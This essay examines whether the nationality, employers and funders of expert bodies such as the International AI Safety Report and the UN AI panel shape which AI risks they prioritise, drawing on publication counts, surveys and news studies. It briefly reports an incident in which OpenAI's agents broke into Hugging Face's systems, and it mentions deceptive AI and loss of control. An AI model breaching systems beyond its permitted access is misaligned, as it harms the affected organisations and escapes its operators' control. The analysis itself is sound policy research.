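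One reason researchers share their funders' views is that funders choose people who already agree with them. Bengio's nonprofit develops a guardrail for AI agents, and donors who fear uncontrolled agents pay for it. Bengio presumably founded it because he had the same fear, in which case he held the opinion before he received the money. A list of grants can't show whether a recipient's opinion came before the funding or resulted from it. Comparing researchers' views before and after a grant would help, as would comparing the views of applicants who narrowly won a grant with those of applicants who narrowly missed one.

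This reply defends individual members better than it defends the panel as a whole. Suppose ten researchers apply for grants, five worried most about loss of control and five about lost jobs, and a funder supports four from the first group and one from the second. If only those five can then work on AI risk full time, and a chair recruits from them, four of the five candidates will put loss of control first, although nobody has changed their mind. The larger one foundation's share of the funding, the more its preferences determine who is available.

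Rival funders limit this effect, and donors can also fund work outside the causes they are known for. The Future of Life Institute, whose stated mission is to steer technology away from extreme risks, also paid for a database of political deepfakes, according to *Future of Life Institute* by Purdue's GRAIL. The Omidyar Network has funded both the UN panel and Tech Policy Press, which published the criticisms by Tucker and colleagues. The critics' own lab has grants from the European Union and Sweden's Wallenberg Foundation, and Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

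Readers can also too easily match a text to a donor's interests after the event. In a September 2026 brief, the UN panel treated the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents mainly as a loss-of-control problem. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that this turns a company's misconduct into a technical puzzle. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, had already complained that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it. If these critics are right, the panel's approach suits the companies. But the brief also drew attention to a serious failure at OpenAI, which might please a shareholder in its rival Anthropic, or alarm one who expected stricter rules for both. Because a donor's interests could be made to fit any of these outcomes, the text alone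 can't show whether they influenced the panel.

Britain pays for the Safety Report and isn't among the UN panel's named donors, yet both bodies give loss of control a prominent place. The Omidyar Network's money therefore isn't necessary for that emphasis. This doesn't rule out influence from the funders of members' employers, because Bengio leads one body and co-chairs the other, and the same philanthropists back his nonprofit.

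Companies can also affect a report without paying anyone involved in it. The UN panel warns that developers conduct many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel's own claims about what AI can do rely heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. The panel would still depend on that evidence if its members gave up all their grants and shares, unless it had another source of test results.

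## Who are the world's AI risk experts, and do they differ by region or employer?

If expertise explains the makeup of the Safety Report's writing team, the team should resemble the field it draws on. It does so only partly, judging by researchers' counts of who publishes on AI safety. American institutions supply somewhat more of the writers than their share of the research would suggest, British institutions supply several times their share, and Chinese institutions supply a small fraction of theirs.

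### Where the research comes from

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University found that 11,829 English-language articles on AI safety from 2019 to 2024, or 21 per cent of the total, had an author at an American organisation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted papers at six leading conferences on responsible AI, which includes fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. The table compares each country's percentage share of both counts with its share of the Safety Report's writers, classified by their employer's country. The most-cited articles are the top tenth by citations in each year.

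| | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Most-cited safety articles | Responsible-AI papers, 2025 | Safety Report writers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21 | 30 | 26 | 33 |
| China | 12 | 16 | 53 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 6 | 7 | 33 |
| Canada | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| India | 4 | 2 | under 2 | 0 |

Britain's representation ratio on the writing team is about 8 when measured against ETO's articles, and China's is 0.25. Measured against only the most-cited articles, the ratios are about 5.5 and 0.2. A team of 33 in proportion to all the articles would have had about four writers from Chinese institutions and one from India. The team is therefore less balanced than the field, mainly because Britain is overrepresented and China is underrepresented. The UN panel is closer to the field in its share of members who work in the United States, which is about 18 per cent, or at least seven people.

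The conference figures need some caution. Stanford HAI reported 788 papers from the United States and 322 from China in 2024. A year later, the American figure had halved to 394 and the Chinese figure had risen to 812, while the total number of papers at these conferences had grown by 19 per cent. Chinese AI research has grown fast, but American output seems unlikely to have halved in a year, so a change in the counting may explain part of the reversal.

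ETO's figures have a similar problem. *The state of global AI safety research*, which covered 2017 to 2022, reported that 40 per cent of articles had American authors. *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covered 2018 to 2023, put the share at 30 per cent, and it is now 21 per cent. Output grew more slowly in the United States (66 per cent between 2019 and 2024) than in China (365 per cent) or India (1,481 per cent). But the American total also fell, from about 13,500 articles (30 per cent of roughly 45,000) in the second count to 11,829 in the latest. Replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised that total, so ETO's data or its way of identifying safety articles must have changed as well.

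### What the counts miss

According to its *Documentation*, ETO uses statistical models to find safety articles in a large database, and it defines safety broadly. It credits each article in full to every country where an author works, instead of using fractional counting, which splits the credit. Fractional counting can change the results. In the sample that Strauss and colleagues used, it raises companies' share of generative AI papers from 26 to 30 per cent.

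*AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025) counted governance research by the country of each paper's corresponding author, the one who handles queries about it. Across nine types of AI system, the United States led or tied for the lead in eight, and China led in the other. Some of these leads mean very little, since there were only two papers on social scoring.

ETO leaves out articles without an English title or abstract, which lowers China's total and probably those of Latin America and French-speaking Africa. An article that doesn't name its authors' institutions is included in the world total but not in any country's, so every country's share is too low. The count also depends on how the field is defined. A study of how delivery apps treat riders in Nairobi may be about a danger of AI, but if its author never calls it AI safety research, a model trained to find such research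 could easily miss it.

Much of the work also appears outside journals. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), an early count based on keyword searches, noted that a considerable amount of interesting research was available only as preprints or blog posts. This may explain part of Britain's large share of the writing team, because several British nonprofits that employ writers publish many of their reports on their own websites. These counts don't show how large that part is.

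Universities dominate ETO's list of institutions. Carnegie Mellon comes first with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. In AI research as a whole, the five largest producers between 2017 and 2022 were all Chinese, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. Companies are more prominent when measured by citations. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for work on safety and reliability than any of the six American universities in the study. The writing team has no company researchers, though they would have had a strong claim to seats if the chair had picked writers by citations alone.

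Including more people who study discrimination would not necessarily add more countries. *Whose fairness?* (2026) found that the United States dominated research on bias in AI, with 1,145 authors, while South Asia, Africa and Latin America were substantially underrepresented. Countries also specialised. Chinese institutions supplied 10.5 per cent of first authors in a technical branch on networks of linked data, but only 1.3 per cent in general work on fairness.

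All these counts go by where people work. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of about 540 AI researchers, recorded both where they lived and where they came from. Only 18 per cent lived in Asia, but 49 per cent came from there, while 45 per cent lived in North America and 15 per cent came from there. A panel of American-based researchers could therefore include many Asian nationals even if nobody set out to recruit them. Emigration explains much less of the shortage of Africans, since only four respondents came from Africa and one lived there.

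### A survey of 272 experts

Publication counts show what people study, which may differ from what worries them most. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts directly, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran monthly from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

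The experts assessed 24 risks taken from a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that had combined 74 earlier lists. Except in a question about their top concerns, they rated only risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies carried on as usual, and then assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. These were the five most severe risks under business as usual:

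| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. With mitigation, mean severity fell by about half a point or slightly less for every risk, and only five still had a chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent. Three of the five are in the table, and the other two are environmental harm (12 per cent) and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent).

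A catastrophe here means either over a million deaths or a financial loss of over $100 billion, so these numbers aren't estimates of the chance of human extinction. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030. The 18 chances can't be added up because one disaster might count under several headings.

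When the experts each picked their top three concerns from the full list, their choices varied widely. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, picked by 26.8 per cent of them, followed by power centralisation (23.5 per cent), disinformation and influence (22.1 per cent), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared reality (21.6 per cent each). Overreliance on AI ranked eighth in these choices but 20th by severity, which suggests that people rank dangers differently when they look beyond their own specialism.

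The experts also considered AI users and members of the public affected by AI decisions to be the most exposed. They gave governments and developers of general-purpose AI the main responsibility for protecting these groups. Among industries, they saw the information sector, finance and national security as the most vulnerable.

The sample resembles the expert panels it might be used to check. Of the 211 people who gave a region, 43.1 per cent were in North America, 36.0 per cent in Europe, 8.1 per cent in Asia and 7.1 per cent in Oceania. Six people were in the Middle East, three in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two (0.9 per cent) in Africa. Of the 227 who gave an employer, 45 per cent worked at universities, 24 per cent at other research organisations, and nine people at frontier AI companies. Men made up 68 per cent of those who gave a gender.

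Some of the same people appear on the rosters too. The study's co-authors, many of whom took part as experts, include Kwan Yee Ng of the Safety Report's writing team, Aleksandra Korolova of the UN panel and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who chairs the EU's panel. The researchers found experts through their own database, referrals, professional networks and a public form. They acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may worry more about AI than other experts do. (An Australian bank, Commonwealth Bank, paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the data or analysis, according to the paper.)

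### Do the groups disagree?

Saeri and colleagues report the ratings for the whole panel and don't break them down by region or employer. The data are public, so others could do so, but the small groups would limit what they could learn. Take the question on top concerns, where about a quarter of the experts chose each of the leading risks. Before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, the gap between two groups of sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$ has to be larger than about

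$$1.96\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}.$$

A difference between the 91 North Americans and 76 Europeans would have to be at least 13 percentage points to show up. Between the 102 university staff and the nine people from frontier companies, it would have to be about 30 points. Two people are also too few to represent the views of a continent.

Older surveys did find regional gaps. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine-learning researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a 50% chance of this within about 30 years, compared with 74 years for those from North America. These forecasts concern timing, and someone who expects powerful AI soon may still think it will be safe. The gap may well have changed since then, because AI has advanced so much.

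A more recent survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), compared safety researchers, academics and people in industry. ("P(doom)" is slang for the estimated probability that AI leads to catastrophe.) These labels mix subject with employer, because a safety researcher may work at a university or a company. The survey included 111 people across the three groups, so it could miss fairly large differences. If the groups were equal in size and opinion was evenly split, a gap between two of them would have to exceed about 23 percentage points to be statistically significant.

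Differences between disciplines are better documented. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers from two AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. Ethics papers had long dealt with injustice and harms that people already experience, while safety papers mostly dealt with dangers that more capable systems might pose. Researchers in both fields worried about transparency and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used an AI model to score how much each paper engaged with the other field, and classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged. This figure probably overstates the hostility, since there is little reason for a technical paper on, say, loan decisions to discuss runaway AI. Only 32 papers deliberately confronted the other field.

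*Whose Safety?* (2026) argues that the safety field's own definition leaves some people out. It found that safety research grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of accepted papers over six years and overtook ethics research, yet none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities. Many technical papers name no community at all, so this finding alone doesn't show that safety researchers care less about Black people than about others. But it suggests that a panel of safety researchers would have little published work of their own to draw on if they wrote about those communities.

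The measured differences between employers are fairly small. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers dealt with high-stakes uses such as medicine and finance, or with problems such as misinformation and persuasion. The clearest difference was in research on ethics and bias, which companies had largely left to academics.

People in the same country and the same kind of job can disagree more sharply than any of these groups do. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI models to extract arguments about AI risk from interviews on an American podcast. They compared, for example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun, who thinks the catastrophic risks are manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both are professors at American universities. The two agree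 that extinction would be unacceptable and on what AI can do now, but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from failures. In general, Koçak and colleagues found that guests disagreed about existential risk and jobs mainly because their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect differed.

If experts share the same values and disagree about forecasts, their nationality may matter less than the evidence. But beliefs about causes may come partly from experience, and someone who has watched a call centre close in Manila may have a different view of whether displaced workers find new jobs. Koçak and colleagues found that optimists and pessimists about jobs often weren't contradicting each other. When they paired opposing conclusions, 82 per cent of the pairs on existential risk were incompatible, compared with 37 per cent on employment. In debates like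 the one about jobs, new members of an expert body might add subjects to its report without changing anyone's mind. Koçak and colleagues studied podcast guests, who aren't a fair sample of the world's experts.

African researchers' published concerns overlap with those of the mostly Northern Delphi panel. Samuel Segun, who was on the panel, and his colleagues name large-scale disruption of labour markets and the manipulation of public opinion as dangers for Africa, and both rank fairly high in the Delphi results. Segun and his colleagues put more weight than the panel does on the human rights of the people most exposed to economic harm, and on testing AI in more than 25 African languages. The two groups may therefore differ less on the broad categories of risk than on which problems within them deserve attention.

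### Africa's share against two baselines

Africa has about 19 per cent of the world's people. Its share of AI safety research is harder to establish because no African country is in ETO's top ten. For AI research in general, the AI Index groups North Africa with the Middle East and counts sub-Saharan Africa separately. The two regions together produced 4.27 per cent of AI publications, iAfrica reports. Africa's share of all scientific output, roughly 1.2 per cent, can serve as a stand-in. The table uses the earlier counts for the UN panel and the Safety Report.

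| | Africans | Share | Ratio to population | Ratio to research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi sample | 2 of 211 | 0.9% | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| UN panel, by nationality | 8 of 40 | 20% | 1.05 | 17 |
| UN panel, by workplace | 3 of 40 | 7.5% | 0.39 | 6 |
| Safety Report writers, by workplace | 0 of 33 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Africa has two people in the Delphi sample, which is only a twentieth of what its share of the world's population would predict but close to what its share of research would predict. On the UN panel, counted by workplace, Africa is clearly under-represented relative to its population but over-represented sixfold relative to its research. Counted by nationality, Africa's share of the panel almost exactly matches its share of the world's population and is 17 times its share of research.

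The Safety Report's 33-person writing team includes no one from an African institution, so its ratio is zero relative to both population and research. If the team were drawn at random in proportion to population, it would have about six Africans on average, and about one draw in a thousand would have none. In proportion to research, the expected number is 0.4, and about two draws in three would have none. The absence of African institutions is therefore strong evidence that the team's makeup doesn't follow population, but hardly any evidence that the chair passed over African researchers.

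This stand-in for Africa's share of the relevant research could be wrong. If the true share were three times as high, at 3.6 per cent, the Delphi ratio would fall to about 0.26, while Africa's share of the UN panel would still be at least twice its share of the research. Research output also isn't a neutral measure of who has something to contribute. Okolo and Raji describe universities in poorer countries that lack computing power, up-to-date courses and specialist staff, and a panel matched to shares of published papers would reflect those shortages.

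### How much could a different makeup change?

Suppose a survey takes the average of its members' ratings. If one group gains seats at the expense of everyone else, then

$$\text{change in average} = \text{change in share} \times \text{difference between groups}.$$

If the groups don't differ, the average stays the same however many seats change hands. Raising Africa's share of the Delphi sample from 0.9 to 19 per cent would be a change of 18 percentage points. Imagine that African experts rated inequality and unemployment half a point higher than the others did, which is about as much as mitigation lowered the ratings. The average would then rise by

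$$0.18 \times 0.5 = 0.09$$

on a five-point scale. Even if every African gave the risk a 5 and everyone else gave it a 1, the change would be only 0.72.

The five most severe risks are only 0.05 apart, and a change of 0.09 would lift a risk from 3.40 to 3.49, level with the top three. A different mix of experts could therefore change the ranking while barely changing how dangerous the experts think each risk is. This would matter to officials who fund only the top five risks, and they might be putting too much trust in an order that a few different volunteers could have changed.

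The measured difference between employers implies a very small effect on the UN panel's work. Seven of the panel's 40 members work for companies. If academics replaced all seven, and both groups matched the publication patterns that Strauss and colleagues found, the share of the panel's work on high-stakes uses and problems would rise by about a third of a percentage point ($0.175 \times 2$). Discipline could matter more. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 per cent of ethics researchers and 10 per cent of safety researchers put discrimination among their top three concerns. Giving ethics researchers 12 of the 40 seats in place of safety researchers would then raise the share of panel members with that concern by 15 percentage points, even if all 12 came from the same countries as the people they replaced.

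This arithmetic holds only if members keep their own views and each view counts equally. Neither is quite true of a panel that writes a report. A chair can disregard a majority of the advisers, and one member can persuade everyone else with a fact they didn't know. For example, to report the danger that the health chatbot might misunderstand a woman whose waters had broken, a panel would need only one member who spoke her language and whom the writers were willing to hear.

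## Do bodies with a different makeup adopt different risk categories?

The preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) includes an example much like the misread phrase about a woman's waters. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". One of the panel's 40 members, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, is Ethiopian, but the panel doesn't say who proposed the example, and any member could have found it in published research.

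Bodies with more people from the Global South adopt broader lists of risks. The 2026 Safety Report has no section on bias, privacy or the environment, while the UN panel and the African Union cover each of these separately. But the 2025 edition of the Safety Report had sections on all three, even though its writers worked in almost the same mix of countries.

### Four lists of dangers

The table compares the last two editions of the Safety Report with the UN panel's preliminary report and the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024). "Yes" means the danger has a section heading in the Safety Report, a domain or labelled finding in the UN report, or a named item in the African Union's lists of risks.

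| Danger | Safety Report 2025 | Safety Report 2026 | UN panel 2026 | African Union 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, as an evidence gap | No |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Effects on jobs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human autonomy | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bias | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Environment | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
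| Privacy | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The AI divide between countries | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Market concentration | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Culture and indigenous knowledge | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Child safety | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The African Union groups the main AI risks under four headings. The first, environmental risks, covers carbon emissions, electronic waste, and data centres' use of fresh water for cooling in regions already short of it. System-level risks are bias and loss of privacy. Structural risks are job losses, the AI divide, gender inequality and threats to intellectual property. The last heading, risks to African values, covers disinformation and hate speech, foreign influence that undermines national sovereignty, and AI systems that appropriate or misrepresent indigenous knowledge. The UN panel's domain on "cultural and individual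 flourishing" is the closest match to that heading, and the Safety Report has no equivalent.

The bodies sometimes agree on a danger but put it in different categories. For example, all of them cover AI-generated disinformation. Bengio and colleagues put influence and manipulation under malicious use, which draws attention to the people who spread it. The UN panel puts it under human rights, information and democracy, and wants regulators to look at the systems that target and amplify content, because policing individual posts will always lag behind. The African Union treats it as a threat to social cohesion, and its proposals include teaching people to judge what they read.

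Categories can also pass from one body to another without a change of members. Later in its strategy, the African Union lists three kinds of safety threat: those in the digital sphere, such as cyberattacks and fraud; those to political systems and societies; and physical threats, as generative AI becomes part of infrastructure and military systems. A footnote credits this list to a British government paper on generative AI. The contributors the African Union thanks are mostly officials of African institutions, with some from UNESCO and other international bodies. Counting them would not reveal the British influence on the list.

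The strategy is also a different kind of document from the other three. African governments adopted it through the African Union's Executive Council to promote AI as well as manage its risks, whereas the Safety Report and the UN panel review research. Ministers and scientists would probably list different risks even if they all came from the same country.

Mandates differ too. The African Union discusses autonomous weapons and warns that an AI system that wrongly predicts a conflict could help cause one, as each side responds to the other's preparations. The UN panel left out military AI because the General Assembly's resolution limits the panel to civilian uses.

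### A narrower report from a similar team

Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 Safety Report to "emerging risks" after what they call extensive consultation. They left broader concerns to the UN panel and others, and argued that rigorous analysis of frontier AI risks is especially valuable because those risks are so uncertain. They also cited the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments linked misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity to frontier AI, while recognising AI's wider effects on human rights, fairness and privacy.

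The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report had sections on bias, the environment, privacy, copyright, the global divide in AI research and market concentration. The next edition dropped them and added one on human autonomy. All the dropped topics matter to countries without large AI companies of their own. For example, e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more* quotes the 2025 edition's warning that AI's water use could become a "substantial threat to the environment and the human right to water".

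The makeup of the writing team changed much less. The combined share of writers at American and British organisations barely changed. Most of the writers were new in 2026, and a few more than before came from nonprofits, so a shift between sectors may have played some part. But the chair decides the scope, and the new writers probably worked to a plan he had already approved.

In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a blog post about an early edition, Bengio had earlier described a broad approach to safety that included bias, disinformation, economic disruption, environmental damage and loss of control. He has led both broad and narrow editions, so his research interests can't fully explain the narrowing.

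The Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026 and left some subjects to the UN panel, which had no members until the General Assembly appointed them nine days later. Five months later, the panel covered bias, privacy and the environment, but it gave copyright no heading. It mentions copyright, for example, when it lists legal clarity about training data among the things that would attract private investment.

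Britain may also have influenced the scope. In February 2025, as planning for the second edition began, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That institute supplies most of the report's secretariat, and the second edition had no section on bias. The timing suggests British influence, but Bengio's stated reasons explain the missing bias section equally well, and they also explain why copyright and the environment lost their sections.

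India, which was about to host the next summit, had less visible effect on the headings. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness. Vaishnaw called fair access to computing power and data essential, and listed "concentration of power" among the subjects the edition reviews. The edition has no heading for either access or concentration of power.

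### The UN panel's first brief

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first brief in September 2026, on loss of control. Half the panel's members are nationals of Global South countries, which might have led readers to expect it to start with the dangers that the Safety Report had dropped. In July, the panel had said that its planned briefs would include the environment, child safety, and how well governance instruments work. That list was open-ended but did not mention loss of control.

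The choice fits the objection Tucker and colleagues had made in July, that the panel's emphasis on catastrophic risk mirrors its prominent members' research. They added that the panel covered the harms and inequalities of existing systems in much less depth. They were objecting to the panel's failure to explain how it chose and ranked its topics, which left readers unable to tell whether a danger was prominent because members had weighed the alternatives or because of who the members were.

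The structure of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* only partly supports this objection. Three of its eight main findings concern inequality between countries or the concentration of AI in a few hands, one concerns human rights, and another concerns the damage AI can do to a shared sense of reality. Loss of control is the first of nine points in the finding on AI agents. The emphasis that Tucker and colleagues describe is easier to see in the publicity. On the report's official web page, the "central warning" is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

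In statements that Xinhua quoted, the two co-chairs stressed different things. Bengio spoke of deceptive AI and the possibility of catastrophic harm. Maria Ressa said that the forces driving AI forward "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits".

Members' own research has clearly shaped parts of the report, including some that are not about catastrophe. The panel estimates that over 1,000 languages have the foundations needed for inclusion in AI systems, while current models serve only a small fraction of the world's languages. Its source is a 2026 paper co-written by one of its members, Anna Korhonen. It also cites research by another member, Tuka Alhanai, on how language models perform in African languages. Korhonen is a Finn who works in Cambridge, and Alhanai works in Abu Dhabi. Members' influence, which worries Tucker and colleagues, can therefore also bring in neglected subjects,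 and the members who bring them in need not come from the places most affected.

Defenders of the panel can reply that events justified the choice of brief. The panel had promised briefs on pressing issues as they arose, and that summer OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Bengio explained that researchers had long named three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. Governments needed to understand the breach quickly, while an environmental brief could wait a few months.

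This is a good reason for the choice, though other subjects could be considered just as urgent. The panel had already reported an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 Global South countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes, and that the numbers are rising alarmingly. A panel that prioritised harms already under way might have started with these deepfakes.

The Safety Report and the UN panel are also hard to treat as independent cases, so agreement between them counts for less. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Two more members of the panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. The panel repeatedly cites the 2026 Safety Report, including for the "evidence dilemma", the problem that officials may have to act on AI before they have good evidence because it may be too late if they wait.

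Salvaggio sees Bengio's concern with existential risk even in the panel's definition of AI, which describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" and leaves out the people who set their objectives. But Salvaggio's own comparison of definitions suggests that this omission has an earlier source. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives". It dropped "human-defined" in 2023, more than two years before the panel had any members, and the EU also left it out of its AI Act. The panel went further than either, but it was following a trend in official definitions.

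Loss of control raises a similar problem. The subject appears in the Safety Report's broad and narrow editions and in the UN panel's work, all led by Bengio, so his influence could explain why it persists. But governments had named problems of control in the Bletchley Declaration before the first edition existed. Bengio is also one of the UN panel's 40 members, and many of the others, including those from the Global South, may share his concern. Minutes of the panel's meetings could show who proposed the subject and whether anyone argued for a different one.

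### What African governments and newspapers emphasise

A more representative panel would adopt different categories only if the people it added had different priorities. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) looked for those priorities in what African governments say. They read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten African states and the African Union, as well as the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the African Union. They rated each country's texts on several scales, including emphasis on development and attention to safety.

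All 14 strategies strongly emphasised development. On safety, only Morocco's and Nigeria's scored high, six scored medium or medium-high, and six scored low. When governments discussed dangers, they mostly named familiar ones, such as disinformation, privacy, bias, cybercrime and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little discussion of what they call structural safety, which includes the concentration of power, the weakening of democratic oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals that conflict with human welfare.

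They conclude that structural risks seem to get "no attention at all" in these policies, but this overstates their own findings. They report that Kenya's strategy identifies data colonialism and the power of platforms as problems. The African Union warns that AI from outside the continent could undermine national sovereignty. These concerns are about who holds power, though they don't involve machines escaping control.

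The ratings are also rough. Iluobe and Selvan report no check on whether two readers would score a text the same way. They left out some material because of its language and looked only at occasions when AI was the main subject. A country's score can also depend on the kind of text. Ethiopia, for example, scores medium-high on safety in its strategy but low in its speeches. Most African states have no AI strategy, so the sample represents the governments most engaged with the subject.

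A bigger limitation is that governments may not speak for their publics. A minister who hopes to attract investment has good reason to talk about growth, and a government that uses AI to watch its critics is unlikely to dwell on the dangers of surveillance. People who live beside a new data centre may care most about water. The African Union puts environmental risks first, but African AI governance in general pays too little attention to energy, water and carbon emissions, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Green AI Governance in Africa*, which names Senegal and Zimbabwe as exceptions. Iluobe and Selvan give Senegal a low score for safety, so how careful a country looks can depend on which risks the reader has in mind.

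If African governments chose their own nominees to an international panel, the panel might write more about growth and less about danger of any kind. Most critics of the current panels are asking for a different change of emphasis.

News coverage also shows which AI risks people in different regions hear about. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles on AI from national news outlets between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the AI model GPT-4o to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from 16,312 articles in 27 countries. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these effects by hand, and the model sorted the rest. The table gives the share of articles that mentioned each kind of risk.

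| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, election disinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Overreliance, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, toxic speech | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Carbon emissions, water use | 1.9% |

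Societal risks were the most common category in every region, followed by legal and rights-related risks. Societal risks appeared in 55.6 per cent of African articles, 52.2 per cent of European ones, 48.6 per cent of Asian ones and 43.0 per cent of Middle Eastern ones. African outlets covered existential risks the least, while European and Middle Eastern outlets covered them the most, at about 9 per cent.

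Political leaning may divide newspapers more than geography does. Legal and rights-related risks appeared in 34.6 per cent of African articles and 34.3 per cent of European ones, but in 52.1 per cent of articles from left-wing European outlets. The last figure is less certain than the others because those outlets supplied only 2.5 per cent of the European articles. A panel with members from every continent could still miss this kind of disagreement if they all had similar politics.

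Allaham and colleagues sampled English-language outlets, which misses most of what people read in French, Arabic or Swahili, and their study had no South American region. Because of paywalls and missing pages, they could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had selected. GPT-4o's sorting agreed only moderately with their own, scoring 0.60 on a measure where 1 is perfect, so they analysed only the six of the 12 categories in which it had found at least 70 per cent of the relevant cases. The excluded categories included structure and power, which might have shown whether newspapers outside the rich countries express more concern about who controls AI.

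Editors also choose stories for their novelty and appeal. The environment appears in only one article in 50, but few people would give it less space in an expert report for that reason.

### Differences between sectors

The same study gives a hint that an organization's sector affects which risks it lists. Allaham and colleagues started with a list of AI risks that other researchers had drawn from eight government and 16 company policies. When they sorted news reports by hand, they had to add 16 categories, including environmental risks, existential risks, overreliance on AI and its use by authoritarian governments. Companies and governments presumably write policies about things they intend to control, and neither has much incentive to list its own abuses.

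An earlier study, *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021), directly compared sectors using 112 documents on AI ethics from 25 countries, published between 2016 and mid-2019. It recorded how many of 25 ethical topics each document covered and in what depth. Documents from governments and nongovernmental organisations covered more topics than those from companies and engaged more with law and regulation.

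This is better evidence that makeup has an effect than the comparison of the Safety Report with the UN panel, because it covers many documents of a similar kind. But each document expressed an organisation's position, whereas the company scientists on the UN panel serve in a personal capacity and have to agree on a text with academics. The difference that Schiff and colleagues found may therefore be much smaller on the panel. The effect might also go in an unexpected direction, if an employee of one company is keen to discuss the failures of another.

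### How to isolate the effect of makeup

The bodies that define AI risk differ in mandate, chair, timing and host as well as makeup. They also rely on evidence produced by others. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that research on AI's effects is concentrated in high-income, English-language settings, and that AI's environmental costs still lack standard measurements. A panel with no members from rich countries would face the same gaps. It might emphasize them more, but it couldn't fill them within a year.

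Chance can also produce differences between reports. Suppose ten dangers are borderline, and any panel has an even chance of giving each one a heading. Two panels with exactly the same makeup would then differ, on average, on

$$10 \times 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 5$$

of the ten. Someone who compared their reports could easily build a persuasive story about nationality out of those five differences.

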